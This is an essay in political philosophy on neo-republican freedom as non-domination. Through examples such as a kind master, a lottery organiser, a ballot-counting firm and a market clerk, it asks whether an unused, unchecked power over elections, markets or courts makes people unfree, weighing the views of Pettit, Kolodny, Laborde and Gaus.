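# Republican non-domination and the unused power that control of AI gives over elections, markets and courts

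## Freedom as non-domination and what makes a procedure fair

Neo-republicanism is a school of political philosophy whose members hold that a person is unfree when someone else could interfere with their choices at will, even if no one ever does. They call this condition domination and freedom from it non-domination. The school is named after the ancient Roman republic and has no tie to any modern party. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton University, has done the most to develop the idea. Other leading defenders include the historian Quentin Skinner and the political theorist Frank Lovett.

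The idea of freedom as non-domination goes back to Rome. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the word "domination" to the Latin *dominatio*, which meant a slave's dependence on the will of a *dominus*, or master. Machiavelli, English republicans such as Milton and Harrington, and American founders such as Jefferson and Madison all drew on the Roman writers, as Lovett recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*. Most English-speaking philosophers have since adopted a different notion of freedom, which goes back to Hobbes, Bentham and Mill. Skinner's historical studies in the 1980s helped revive the Roman notion, and Pettit's book *Republicanism* (1997) gave it its modern form and name.

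### The slave with a kind master

The standard example is a slave whose master means well. The law allows the master to whip the slave whenever he wants. He never wants to, and on most days he leaves the slave alone. Is the slave free?

They are, up to a point, if one accepts the account of freedom that Isaiah Berlin defended in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". Berlin distinguished negative liberty, which people have to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices, from positive liberty, a kind of self-mastery. A gambling addict whom nobody forces to gamble has negative liberty but lacks positive liberty. Berlin preferred negative liberty because a ruler who claims to know what people "really" want can use positive liberty to justify coercing them. Philosophers now usually call negative liberty freedom as non-interference.

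Defining freedom as the absence of interference gives odd results when applied to slavery. A kind master's slaves count as freer than a cruel master's, and a slave who learns to please his master and so escapes more and more punishment counts as freer every year. He is certainly better off, but his master has exactly the same rights over him as before, and it seems strange to say that he has gained any freedom. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave himself, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

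The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a second, similar example. An empire rules a colony whose people have no political rights, but it is indifferent to them and governs them very little. The colonists revolt, win, and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the empire did. If freedom is the absence of interference, independence made them less free. Joseph Priestley saw the problem in 1769, when Britain still taxed its American colonies lightly. He argued that whoever can compel the colonists to pay one penny can compel them to pay their last.

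Neo-republicans conclude that freedom depends on how people stand to one another under law and custom, and that a run of good days is no substitute for it. This changes the remedy too. A gentler master makes for a better life, but only a cut in the master's power makes the slave any freer, and only abolition makes him fully so. (Critics reply that an unused power is merely a risk of interference, and the dispute is still open.)

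Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, presents freedom as non-domination as an extension of Berlin's view. Hobbes thought that a person is unfree only when something blocks the option they actually want. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. He concluded that freedom requires all the doors to be open, including those a person has no wish to walk through. Pettit agrees, and adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut any door at his own discretion, because people would then walk through even an open door only with his permission. Pettit therefore wants freedom not to depend on what anybody else happens to want, just as Berlin wanted it not to depend on what the person happens to want.

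### Interference, arbitrary power and domination

Pettit starts his definition of domination from a single choice, meaning a set of options that are up to the person choosing. Another agent interferes with the choice by removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option, or by credibly threatening to do so. The agent may be an individual or a collective body such as a company or a state.

Suppose an employee is deciding whether to criticise the government in a letter to a newspaper. Her employer removes the option if he intercepts the letter. He replaces it if he attaches a penalty, since writing the letter and keeping her job is a different option from writing it and losing her job. He misrepresents it if he deceives her into thinking that the law forbids such letters. Control of the agenda can also count as removal, because nobody can choose an option that never comes up. Offering her a reward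 does not count as interference so long as she can turn it down, because the offer adds an option and leaves the existing ones unchanged. Berlin's notion of interference was broadly similar, so he and the neo-republicans disagree mostly about whether the absence of interference is enough for freedom.

Pettit's definition of 1997, which Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, treats as the seminal one, has three parts. One party has dominating power over another to the extent that they

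1. have the capacity to interfere,
2. on an arbitrary basis,
3. in certain choices that are open to the other.

A capacity is enough for domination, whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose an employer can fire staff for speaking out but lets everybody say what they like at election time. An employee who speaks up then does so with the employer's permission, and the employer dominates her in that choice even though nothing happens to her. The words "to the extent" matter because domination comes in degrees. It varies with how much the powerful party would lose by interfering, how heavy the available penalties are, and how long the power lasts.

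The word "arbitrary" has caused the most trouble, because neo-republicans don't use it in its ordinary sense of capricious or unfair. A master's power over a slave is arbitrary even if the slave can predict perfectly what the master will do. Discretion, however, is not necessarily arbitrary. Congress leaves a good deal to the judgement of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, but for known purposes to which the bank has to answer.

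Pettit's 2026 paper explicitly distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference, which is unchecked and so depends on the holder's will, from a power of arbitrary interference, which is a power to interfere wrongfully. Readers who confuse the two wrongly think the republican definition of freedom includes a moral judgment. A power can be arbitrary however well its holder uses it. A master who only ever acts for his slave's good still has arbitrary power, while a judge who makes a bad ruling may not, if statute binds her and a higher court can overturn it.

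If "arbitrary" meant "unjust", nobody could say whether a person was free without first settling what justice requires, and "freedom" would just mean whatever is good. Most theorists regard domination as an injustice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). The descriptive reading is compatible with that view, but lets us first establish that somebody holds unchecked power and then argue about how bad it is.

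Neo-republicans give two accounts of what counts as a check on power. On Lovett's procedural account, a power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows, and would still be if circumstances changed considerably. The democratic account requires that the people subject to the power control it themselves, directly or through others. Pettit illustrates this with Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only at twenty-four hours' notice or more, however hard she begs. When she begs and he refuses, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions, whereas the kind master dominates without interfering.

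### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

People are exposed to one another's power in countless small ways, and a theory that counted each as a loss of freedom would be useless. Pettit therefore distinguishes the domination of a choice, which may always be bad to some degree, from the domination of a person, which is the serious complaint. A person is dominated when someone else's power extends to their basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for living well in a society and that all its members can exercise at once. His examples include speaking one's mind, associating with others, moving house, making contracts and changing jobs.

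Basic liberties must be ones that everybody can exercise at once, which rules out driving on whichever side of the road one likes or taking whatever one wants. Pettit adds that the choice must still be worth having when everyone has it. If everyone at a meeting speaks whenever they wish, none of them gets anything out of it, which is why meetings have rules of order. Law and custom have to settle which choices count as basic liberties, and the resulting list will vary with a society's culture and technology.

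In the Roman tradition, freedom is a status that each free person holds equally with others. Cicero thought that liberty had to be equal throughout to count as liberty. Pettit rejects measuring a person's freedom by the number of undominated choices they enjoy, partly because nobody knows how to add them up and partly because everyone would end up with a different total.

Pettit uses the eyeball test to decide how much protection that status requires. People have enough security in their basic liberties when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, whether or not they feel afraid. A woman whose boss has unchecked power to ruin her is therefore unfree even if she bravely defies the boss, and a timid man is still free if the neighbour he cringes before is harmless.

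The security has to be adequate and equal, but it need not be absolute. No legal system stops every burglar, so if freedom required absolute security, nobody would ever have been free. Some penalties are too trivial for the law to address. In other cases, Pettit argues, social norms or the prospect of ostracism may plainly be enough to keep the rich from using certain powers against the poor. Some differences in wealth are also acceptable. A citizen who crosses the country in a private plane and one who does not both have the liberty to travel. The test excludes a gap so wide that one citizen has to avoid displeasing the other.

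The eyeball test is a rule of thumb. Pettit allows that one could in principle quantify the protection required, but he thinks an intuitive test works well in practice, with local standards determining what counts as a good reason for fear. That seems right in clear cases, such as the slave or the worker whom an employer can dismiss on a whim. The test will be less helpful where people disagree about how much power somebody has.

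### Domination by fellow citizens and by the state

Roman republicans used *dominium* for private parties' domination of one another and *imperium* for domination by the state. Pettit calls the first horizontal domination and the second vertical.

The usual horizontal cases are the power of husbands over wives, employers over workers and companies over consumers, and the main remedy is law. Pettit often cites Nora, in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has power over her under the law and culture of the day. Even if Torvald felt nothing but goodwill toward her, he would still have that power, so she would need the law to change. Criminal law, contract law and the right to divorce or to form a union all reduce such powers. So does welfare support, because people with nothing to live on have to take whatever terms a stronger party offers.

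But laws need a state to enforce them, and a state strong enough to protect everyone from everyone else is strong enough to dominate them all. It cannot solve this by leaving people alone, since taxing, legislating and punishing are all forms of interference and it has to do them. The way out resembles Andrea's arrangement with Bob. The state may interfere without dominating, in Pettit's view, if the citizens share equally in controlling how it does so, through elections, through the courts, and through the press and the streets. (He has a separate benchmark for this, the tough-luck test, on which those who lose a public decision should have good reason to put it down to bad luck and not to a hostile will.)

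On this account elections and courts are part of what makes people free, and a good deal depends on whether those procedures are fair.

### Three kinds of procedural justice

The usual starting point for that question is section 14 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the American philosopher John Rawls. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, sets out his distinctions and examples. The distinctions depend on whether there is a standard for a fair result independent of the procedure, and whether the procedure reliably meets it.

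**Perfect procedural justice** requires an independent standard for a fair outcome and a procedure that always meets it. For example, two people who want to share a cake fairly can have one cut and the other choose. The standard is that each should get at least half by her own estimation, and the procedure always meets it because the one who cuts has every reason to cut evenly.

**Imperfect procedural justice.** A criminal trial also has an independent standard, which is that the court should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. But no set of rules guarantees that result, and even a properly conducted trial will sometimes convict an innocent person.

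**Pure procedural justice** applies when there is no standard for a fair outcome independent of the procedure. In a fair gamble such as a lottery, nobody deserves to win, so any outcome is fair if every ticket had an equal chance and the organisers ran the draw properly.

The procedures for the cake and the trial are good because of the results they tend to produce, whereas the result of the lottery is good only because of the procedure. Cheating therefore does different damage in the two settings. A bribed jury may still convict the right man by luck, but a rigged lottery cannot pick the right winner by luck, because no entrant is the right winner before the draw.

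People judge the fairness of elections and markets largely as they judge a lottery's, by whether the procedure was followed. They accept whoever wins an election if votes counted equally under known rules, and whatever price a market sets if buyers and sellers dealt freely and without fraud. They call a court trial fair when an impartial judge hears both sides under settled rules, because that gives the best available chance of reaching the verdict that the facts and the law require.

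In all of these cases, fairness seems to depend on what the procedure produces and whether people follow it. Suppose that the organiser of a lottery can swap the winning ticket whenever she likes, and nobody could stop her or catch her. In thirty years she has never done it, so every ticket has had an equal chance in every draw and no player has lost money because of her. Her position over the players is much like the kind master's over his slaves. Is anything wrong if someone could alter an election, a market or a court at will in the same way, but never does?

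## When a power that nobody uses counts as domination

For republicans, the trouble with the lottery organiser depends on what kind of power she has. Pettit does not number the conditions in his 2026 paper, but one can pick out five of them. An agent's unused power makes another person unfree when

1. the agent exists,
2. it has the means to interfere in the person's choice,
3. it knows that it has them,
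4. nothing but its own will holds it back, and
5. the choice is one of the person's basic liberties.

If a case meets every condition except the one about basic liberties, the agent dominates a choice but not yet a person.

### How the test works

On Pettit's account, only an agent can dominate, so storms, illness and bad luck don't count. An agent is anything that can achieve a goal fairly reliably in changing circumstances, guided by its representations of them, so companies and town councils qualify as well as people. A council would dominate the residents of one district if it could discriminate against them whenever it liked. Poverty and sexist customs are not agents, but they matter to Pettit because they leave people open to domination by agents.

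The means can be a legal right, a weapon or a set of keys. Republicans disagree about whether the means have to last. Pettit thinks that a mugger who catches somebody in an empty street dominates his victim, if only for a few minutes. Laborde (2024) sides with Gädeke against him in *Being Free, Feeling Free*. She argues that a lucky mugger does not dominate anyone where the law works and most people support it.

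The least intuitive condition is that the person with the power must know he has it. Suppose that a clerk in an election office has a password that mistakenly opens the whole voter roll. He thinks it opens only his calendar, so although he has the means to strike off any voter, he cannot set out to do it. In Pettit's terms, he has a material power of interfering but not yet a power of interference. Once he finds out, he dominates everyone on the roll until somebody changes the password, even if the discovery appals him. The voters don't have to know about his power. Someone who learns years later that another person could have ruined her at will was less free at the time than she thought.

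The philosopher Niko Kolodny, who criticises republicanism at length in *The Pecking Order* (2023), replies that the clerk's ignorance is hardly an external constraint, and that the clerk will probably discover his power anyway. Pettit thinks it doesn't matter whether the constraint is external. He accepts that the clerk will probably find out, but takes this to mean that the clerk will probably come to dominate the voters, not that he already does.

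That is consistent, but it has the awkward implication that a company could avoid dominating anyone by taking care not to learn what its own systems can do. It is also unclear whether a company dominates anyone if it suspects it has such a power and could find out in an afternoon.

The condition that only the agent's will holds it back is the old requirement that the power be arbitrary, and it is a matter of degree. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit asks whether the agent can interfere "with little or no difficulty or danger". His list of the things that make domination vary oddly includes how congenial the agent finds it to intrude on people. A person with a horror of confrontation may barely be able to do it. But republicans insist that settled kindness does not reduce domination, and it is not obvious why it wouldn't if squeamishness does. Presumably Pettit means a limit on what the agent can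 bring itself to do, as opposed to what it happens to want, though the two are hard to tell apart in real people.

The lottery organiser meets the first four conditions. But people don't need to enter a lottery to live well, so she dominates her players only in one small choice, and they can reasonably ignore it. Suppose the same woman also draws names for military service from the same barrel. Republicans would say that her power to decide who goes to war makes every young person in the country less free, even though she has never misused it.

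### Actual power and possible power

Pettit calls an unused power domination only if it is actual power, meaning that it is possible *for* an agent who is there now to interfere with someone if the agent wants to. It may also be possible *that* an agent will come to have such power, because a newcomer arrives or somebody already present acquires the means. This is possible power, a chance that domination will begin. Without this distinction, it might seem that everybody is unfree, since almost anyone might do almost anything to us one day.

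One can usually tell actual power from power that someone would first have to gain by holding the world fixed, including its laws and locks, and changing only what the other agent wants. Suppose a tenant's neighbour has a key to her flat. He could walk in tonight if he wanted to, so he has actual power over her. A burglar across town may want very much to walk in, but he has no key and doesn't know her address, so something besides his wishes would have to change before he could.

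Pettit accepts that probability matters, and thinks the tenant should worry about each man in proportion to how likely he is to enter her kitchen. But he thinks the neighbour also gives her a separate reason for concern, because she is already under his power. This concern stays the same whether the chance that the neighbour will use the key is one in ten or one in a million.

Pettit's distinction settles the cases at either extreme, but those in between require judgement. Suppose that the neighbour has no key, but a locksmith round the corner would cut him one without asking questions. If only his wishes changed, he could be in the flat within the hour, so he seems to have actual power. A stranger with a free month could learn to pick locks. Whether he too has power over the tenant must depend on how much trouble and danger he would face, which is a matter of degree.

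### A lost ballot at odds of 1 in 1,000

Three hypothetical towns holding the same election illustrate the dispute. In Northam, a firm runs the count and could void any ballot at will, undetected. The chance that it will void a given voter's ballot is 1 in 1,000. In Easton, nobody can interfere with the ballots, but a fault in the machines voids them at the same rate. In Weston, a firm has no access to the count today but has a 1-in-100 chance of getting it before polling day. If it does, there is a 1-in-10 chance that it will void a given voter's ballot, so the overall chance is also 1 in 1,000.

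Expected loss is the probability of a loss times its size. If L is the harm to a voter of losing her vote, her expected loss is 0.001 × L in each town.

| Town | What could void the ballot | Chance | Expected loss | Does anyone have power over the ballot today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northam | A firm, at will | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 × L | Yes |
| Easton | A machine fault | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 × L | No |
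| Weston | A firm, if it gains access | 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 × L | No, but someone may acquire it |

(The firms have to pick ballots at random, as the fault does. A firm that went after one party's voters in a close race would do far more damage with the same number of ballots, and the losses would no longer be equal.)

Someone who cares only about expected loss has no reason to prefer one town to another, and would spend a repair budget wherever repairs were cheapest. Pettit would say that all three voters have the same reason to worry about losing their votes, but that the voter in Northam has a further complaint, because her vote counts only if the firm lets it. If the chance of losing a vote were cut to 1 in a million in every town, the expected loss in each would fall a thousandfold, but the Northam voter's further complaint would be just as strong.

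Most people would probably rather vote in Easton than in Northam. This is weaker evidence for Pettit than it seems, because the preference has other explanations. Many people think it worse to be cheated than to be unlucky, so L may be larger in Northam. And anyone who counts only human actions as interference can say that the firm makes the voter in Northam very slightly unfree, whereas the voter in Easton merely runs a risk of bad luck. But both differences shrink along with the probability, and at 1 in a million they are almost zero.

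The best test of Pettit's view is therefore a firm that could tamper with ballots but almost certainly never will, much like the kind master. People who still see a serious complaint in Northam agree with Pettit, and the rest will want an argument for his view.

### Is unfreedom a matter of probability?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of negative liberty, would see almost no grounds for complaint, because they hold that how unfree we are depends on how likely others are to interfere with us. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson have defended a similar view. As Laborde sums up the argument, rogue police officers, muggers, enraged spouses and dictators with nuclear bombs could interfere with any of us at any time, so if that were enough to make us unfree, nobody could ever be free.

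Laborde notes that Carter and Kramer look at which options a person can exercise together. A kind master's slave may be able to insult him or walk to the village, but he probably can't insult him and then walk to the village, because the master would lock him up. The master's likely reaction removes that combination of options even if the slave never tries it, so the slave is less free overall although nobody has interfered with him.

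This also weakens the republican point about the slave who seems to become freer by pleasing his master. A slave who has to flatter his master can no longer carry out any combination of actions that begins with speaking plainly.

But a master might put up with anything from his slave, even insults. Carter and Kramer concede, as Goldwater observes, that on their view whether the slave suffers interference is a contingent fact and a matter of likelihood. If the likelihood is close to zero, so is this part of the slave's unfreedom, which Pettit finds unacceptable.

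Republicans still make some use of probability. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) want societies to arrange their institutions to maximise people's expected non-domination, which requires estimating how likely it is that someone will gain power over others.

Laborde goes further and defines domination as subjection to a "robustly empowered will", meaning that the dominator can count on laws, customs and other people to back him if he decides to interfere. A slave master has this backing because everyone knows that if he turned cruel, other masters would help him or look away, and the courts would do nothing. She calls this full domination and thinks it doesn't depend on how likely he is to turn cruel. An opportunistic mugger in a country with effective laws has no such backing, so he does not dominate passers-by, even though muggers sometimes succeed.

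Laborde calls the cases between these extremes contingent domination. Her main examples are young black men who meet a police patrol and women who run into a group of men in a London park at night. The law is officially on their side, but an officer's colleagues may cover for him, and a court may believe a harasser because of its assumptions about women. Whether the officer or harasser has the power at all depends on who happens to be around and on local attitudes. Laborde argues that people in these cases are unfree in proportion to the probability that the would-be attacker has such backing.

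She replies that freedom depends on the probability that somebody *has* the power, not on the probability that whoever has it will use it. In Weston, the 1-in-100 chance that the firm gets access would bear on the voter's freedom, but the 1-in-10 chance that it then misbehaves would not.

Laborde also asks where the numbers come from. The rate at which police attack the average citizen is a poor guide to the risk one particular man faces. A statistician could class him by age, neighbourhood or clothes and get a different figure each time, which philosophers of probability call the reference class problem. She concludes that one should start from the experience of people who live with the risk, and correct it where shared evidence shows they are mistaken.

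The same problem arises in Northam. Engineers can run Easton's machines a hundred thousand times and count the faults, but the figure for the firm is a forecast of what its directors will decide, and they can change their minds at their next meeting. This is a good reason to distrust any low probability that depends on goodwill. But it concerns how well we can know the probability, so Carter and Kramer could accept it and use a more cautious figure.

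The probability objection therefore works against anyone who treats every conceivable interference as a loss of freedom, a view that republicans such as Pettit and Laborde no longer hold, if they ever did. It is much weaker when a tolerant master actually has the power to interfere but will not use it. Both sides agree about what he can and will do, but disagree about whether his power is itself a loss of freedom, and no further fact about probability would settle that.

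### The general with the missiles

In 2003 Gerald Gaus offered an example that he thought would be awkward for republicans. In the example, an ex-Soviet general in Ukraine kept control of a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s out of nostalgia, and maintained them as a hobby. He never fired one, and Gaus had never heard of him. At the end of the decade the general lost interest and gave the missiles up. Gaus grants that he was a little less secure in those years than he had supposed, but he cannot believe that he became freer when the general gave them up.

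The general easily meets all five conditions. He knows what he has in the shed, and only his own inclinations keep him from launching it at people whose every basic liberty depends on staying alive. Even if domination comes in degrees, he ought to rank near the top, because he can impose the heaviest penalty there is on a vast number of people and nobody can stop him. Only the probability of the threat is small, and republicans have said that probability doesn't affect whether an actual power dominates.

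Some republicans, including Frank Lovett and Christopher McCammon, have tried to exclude the general by arguing that domination occurs only within social relationships, where people have to take one another into account when they decide what to do. Gaus never thought about the general, so on this view the general did not dominate him.

Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, rejects this solution. People who live under someone's power usually watch him warily, but Bryan regards this as a symptom of domination, not part of what it is. A skilled manipulator dominates people who don't know he is manipulating them. If Gaus had learned about the general, he would have had every reason to take the general into account. This fits with Pettit's view that the victim need not know about the domination.

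Bryan accepts that the general dominates people, but adds three conditions to limit how many such cases count as domination. The interference must be something an agent could do intentionally, and it must threaten a person's standing as a citizen. It must also be possible in a world reasonably like ours, which excludes interference that would require changes in the laws of nature or sudden revolutions in how people think. The general's case meets all three conditions.

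Bryan mainly argues that such cases help diagnose institutional failures. If one man in a shed can destroy a city, then people have failed to track decommissioned weapons and to enforce the law, and the city may lack defences or a warning system. These failures can be fixed. The people of a country with good enough missile defences might not be under the general's power at all. Bryan therefore treats the requirement that freedom be robust as a test of institutions, and thinks it is a mistake to use it to measure each person's freedom directly.

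The same answer is meant to cover a case from Paul Sagar. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, could raise its prices steeply whenever it chose, but Sagar thinks it implausible that this makes everyone in the world unfree. Bryan replies that republicans should accept that it does and should want global rules to constrain such powers. Bryan also admits that the more protections a society fixes in place, the less its citizens can decide for themselves.

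Bryan does show that the republican verdict on the general is not silly. The general's neighbours would have been right in the 1990s to demand that someone take his missiles away. But Bryan's argument doesn't show that they were less *free*, which was the point Gaus disputed. Suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance each year that the general would fire, and that a launch would kill a million people. The expected toll would be one death a year, which is reason enough to disarm him without appealing to freedom.

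Nuclear missiles are a bad example for both sides, because the harm is so great that even a tiny probability of it is serious. The claim that the general makes people unfree is also in some tension with the claim that robustness is mainly a test of institutions. A reader who shares Gaus's intuition could keep it and still accept everything Bryan recommends.

### Kolodny's charge of possibilism

Kolodny objects to the republican interest in possibilities as such. He calls republicans "possibilists", and says that what bothers them about a man with power over you is merely that "there is some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you well". He thinks that people should care about how others treat them in the actual world. Wilson (2024), in his review of *The Pecking Order*, calls this part of the book a serious challenge to republicans, partly because others will always have some capacity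 to interfere with us. (Kolodny also argues that if possibilities count, then every group that might gang up on a person already dominates him, an objection that has more to do with how groups act.)

Pettit replies that having power over someone is a fact about the actual world. A glass on a shelf is fragile now, meaning that it would break if dropped, and the master's right to whip his slave is likewise a fact about the present. Kolodny partly concedes this, since he says elsewhere in the book that power depends on what people can do, not only on what they do. In *Replies*, he also reports Elena Icardi's argument that his criticisms don't apply to Gädeke's version of republicanism. Gädeke emphasises the social structures that give some people power over others, and these structures are also part of the actual world.

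So the charge of possibilism fails if it means that republicans are worried about imaginary worlds, since the kind master's power is a fact about the actual world. A better objection is that his kindness is also a fact about the actual world, so republicans must explain why his slave's freedom should depend on the power and not on the kindness. Pettit answers that a slave who relies on his master's kindness is relying on his master's will, and that depending on another's will is what it is to be unfree. This will convince people who already find that idea of unfreedom compelling, but to others it will look like a restatement of the republican definition of freedom.

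### Subordination, and what Nora could do about it

Kolodny explains what is wrong with masters differently. He thinks people object to subordination, which is standing as the inferior of another natural person. Someone can be subordinated by being in another's power, by having less power than the other over how things go in their society, or by receiving less respect and courtesy from others for no good reason. Not every such inequality is objectionable. It matters less if it is brief, confined to one part of life or easy to escape, or if the two people are equals in some other relationship that they both recognise. Kolodny calls these tempering factors.

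Subordination also depends on what the people involved think and feel, which domination mostly does not. Pettit quotes Kolodny's conditions for when the power one person, Hyman, has over another, Loman, becomes subordination. It does if Hyman exercises the power, if he endorses it (for example, by welcoming it or accepting gifts meant to placate him), or if Loman submits to it. Loman submits if he is anxious about what Hyman might do, is grateful to Hyman for not doing it, or behaves as though he were.

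Pettit infers from Kolodny's view that either party could end the subordination without any change in the law. He returns to Torvald and Nora, the couple in *A Doll's House*. Torvald could end it by having goodwill and perhaps even being sorry that the law gives him such power over his wife, or Nora could end it by treating his power with indifference or defiance. Neither would end the domination. Pettit finds it strange that, on Kolodny's view, Nora might have a duty to be defiant and might have only herself to blame if she was not.

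This is a little hasty. By Pettit's own summary, any one of exercise, endorsement and submission is enough for subordination. Subordination therefore continues if Torvald regrets his power but Nora still lies awake worrying about what he might do, or thanks him for his forbearance. It also continues if Nora is defiant but Torvald still enjoys his position. Ending it would take the right attitudes from both of them.

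Even with that correction, the two accounts differ. Suppose that Torvald sincerely renounces his power, Nora stops thinking about it, and the law stays the same. On Kolodny's account she is no longer subordinated, but on Pettit's she is still fully dominated, because she would be back where she started if Torvald changed his mind. Anyone who thinks she has a complaint even before he does so has a reason to prefer Pettit's account, and to want a change in the law as well as in Torvald's attitude.

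Kolodny and Pettit both appeal to the example of slavery. Kolodny argues that words like "mastery" and "servitude" have always meant inferiority to another person, while Pettit says that they mean being at the mercy of that person's power. But slavery is wrong in so many ways, as Pettit grants by quoting the philosopher Jake Zuehl, that it can support either account. The slave is in someone's power, ranks as an inferior, and runs a terrible risk. To find out which of these explains the wrong, one has to consider them separately, and intuitions then become less reliable. In the case of the general, who has power over people with whom he has no relationship, many readers side with Gaus. A man whose neighbours all treat him as a lesser being, though none of them could harm him, surely has a complaint, and Kolodny's account is the one that can explain it.

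Neither Kolodny's account nor Pettit's is more fundamental, because each relies on a basic judgement. Sharp (2023) points out in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy* that Kolodny never explains which of our interests inferiority damages, although he does explain this for other kinds of moral claim. Sharp also finds it unclear why one basic complaint should cover both lack of power and lack of regard. Pettit's basic judgement, that it is bad in itself to depend on another's will, is at least simpler than Kolodny's. It seems best to accept Pettit's suggestion that domination and subordination are different complaints, and that a person may have either or both.

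The difference matters in Northam. Kolodny thinks a firm cannot subordinate anybody, because it is a category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body. The firm's owner is a natural person, so he could subordinate the voters, but only if they were aware of his power, and they have never heard of it. So if he keeps quiet and leaves the ballots alone, he does not seem to subordinate them on Kolodny's account, whereas Pettit would say that he dominates every one of them.

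Kolodny could still object to the owner on other grounds. He believes that people who live under a state's authority should have an equal opportunity to influence its decisions, and an owner who can void ballots in secret has an opportunity that nobody else has. But the owner has that opportunity even if he never uses it, so here Kolodny too would be objecting to an unused power.

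## What it means to dominate a procedure

Republicans object to domination because of what it does to people. Pettit is willing to assume that even the domination of a group matters only because of its effect on the group's members, and the same must hold for a voting system or a court. "A dominated procedure" is therefore shorthand for a procedure that some agent could alter at will and unchecked, which gives that agent power over the people who depend on it.

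Suppose a town called Ashby rents out the twenty stalls in its market hall by sealed bid every January. About sixty traders bid, and most have no other way to make a living. One clerk runs the bidding, and nobody checks his work. He is scrupulously honest, but he still dominates the traders through the bidding. That includes the winners, who have their stalls only because he chose to let the highest bids win.

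### Five points of entry

If the clerk changed his mind, he could interfere at any of five points:

1. **Who may take part.** He could leave a trader off the list of approved bidders.
2. **What participants know.** He could tell a trader that bids are due on Friday when they are due on Thursday.
3. **The rules.** He could announce in December that butchers must now pay a double deposit.
4. **How the rules apply.** He could set aside a winning bid because he finds the handwriting illegible.
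5. **Enforcement.** He could decline to evict last year's tenant, so that the new winner has a lease but no stall.

These are all interference in the sense defined earlier. The missing name removes an option, the double deposit replaces one and the false deadline misrepresents one. Pettit similarly says that the state interferes with citizens when it enacts, administers and enforces laws, and when it decides whether somebody has broken one.

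Unchecked control of a single step may be enough to dominate a procedure. If a clerk can leave a trader off the list of bidders, the trader gains nothing from an honest count of the bids. But a check at one step can make up for a weakness at another. If a magistrate could order the clerk to restore the trader's name and hold the sale again, the clerk would no longer control the list at will. Whether somebody dominates a procedure therefore depends on whether they would get their way after everyone else had had a chance to respond.

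### Three powers of the state and the tough-luck test

Pettit describes three powers through which a state could dominate its citizens. A state has corralling power if it can force people to live within its borders or stop them leaving. It has discriminatory power if it can deal with any individual as it likes, without having to treat like cases alike. Even a state with neither may have discretionary power, the power to impose whatever laws it likes on everybody, regardless of what they think.

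Each power needs a different remedy. The remedy for corralling power is a constitutional rule against fencing people in. For discriminatory power, Pettit relies on the rule of law, meaning general, stable and intelligible laws that people can know and follow, and that different agencies interpret in the same way. He thinks this probably also requires dividing power among officials who check one another, with judges independent of the rest. The remedy for discretionary power is the democratic control described earlier.

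Pettit writes about states, but his distinctions also apply to Ashby. The clerk would have corralling power if he could stop traders from taking their goods to the next town. His power to lose a particular trader's bid is discriminatory. If the council made him treat all traders alike, he could still double every rent, and the traders would need some say over the rules to prevent that. In an undominated sale, traders would be free to go elsewhere, known rules would apply equally to all of them, and they would have a share in setting those rules and a way to challenge the results.

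The tough-luck test describes what a good enough system of popular control should achieve. Suppose a government decides to build a prison near someone's house, and she is unhappy about it. Under such a system, she has good reason to think that the decision was just tough luck and did not depend on officials' hostility or indifference towards her. She may not believe this, and she may keep campaigning against the prison. Pettit even allows that some official may have acted out of spite, as long as the system would have produced the same decision without it.

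Pettit applies the test to a whole system of control, in which people must share equally and which must constrain all three powers, so the reason for confidence has to come from the checks. The clerk of Ashby would pass if the test were applied to each decision separately. He is honest, so every result is the one a properly run sale would have produced, and losers who know him have good reason to put their losses down to luck. But their confidence depends on his character, just as a slave depends on the character of a kind master. If a magistrate could review the sale, a losing trader could be confident in the result even if the clerk hated her.

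Pettit calls his remarks sketchy and offers them to show that the idea is coherent. He does not claim to have shown that any real institutions would pass the test.

### Having more influence and being able to override

The richest trader in Ashby can usually get the stall by the door. That may be unfair, but he gets it by bidding, and he loses if somebody bids more. The clerk can give the stall to anyone, whatever the bids are. Similarly, a newspaper owner who persuades a great many voters still depends on what they decide, while an official who can change the count does not.

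Influence becomes a power to override when its holder can get the result he wants whatever the other participants do. A voter who casts the deciding vote does not have this power, because his vote decides the election only when the others happen to be evenly split. A trader rich enough to outbid everyone for every stall, every year, would have it even if he followed the rules, because the other traders could have stalls only if he left them some. There is no sharp line between him and a trader who is merely prosperous.

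Voters can have equal influence even if someone else can override the result. On Kolodny's formal measure, as Pettit reports it, two voters have equal influence if their votes are equally likely to be decisive, assuming that every pattern of other votes is equally likely. Kolodny admits that the assumption is unrealistic and that a gerrymandered election could meet this standard. The election in Northam could also meet it, though a firm there can void any ballot it likes, because the voting rules are the same for everyone.

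Thomas Simpson (2017) makes a related point in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, using the example of a gang that turns on one of its members. The victim may have had an equal say in what the gang does, but that does not protect him, because he had it only as long as the others chose to respect it. When one party can override a procedure, the other participants are in the same position, even if their shares in it are equal.

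### How people adapt to an unused power

The clerk's power may change what people do even if he never uses it. A fishmonger with a good case against the clerk's brother, who sold her a faulty van, decides not to sue. A baker considers standing for the council on a promise to audit the market office, then decides against it. The clerk has threatened nobody, and might be dismayed to learn of either decision.

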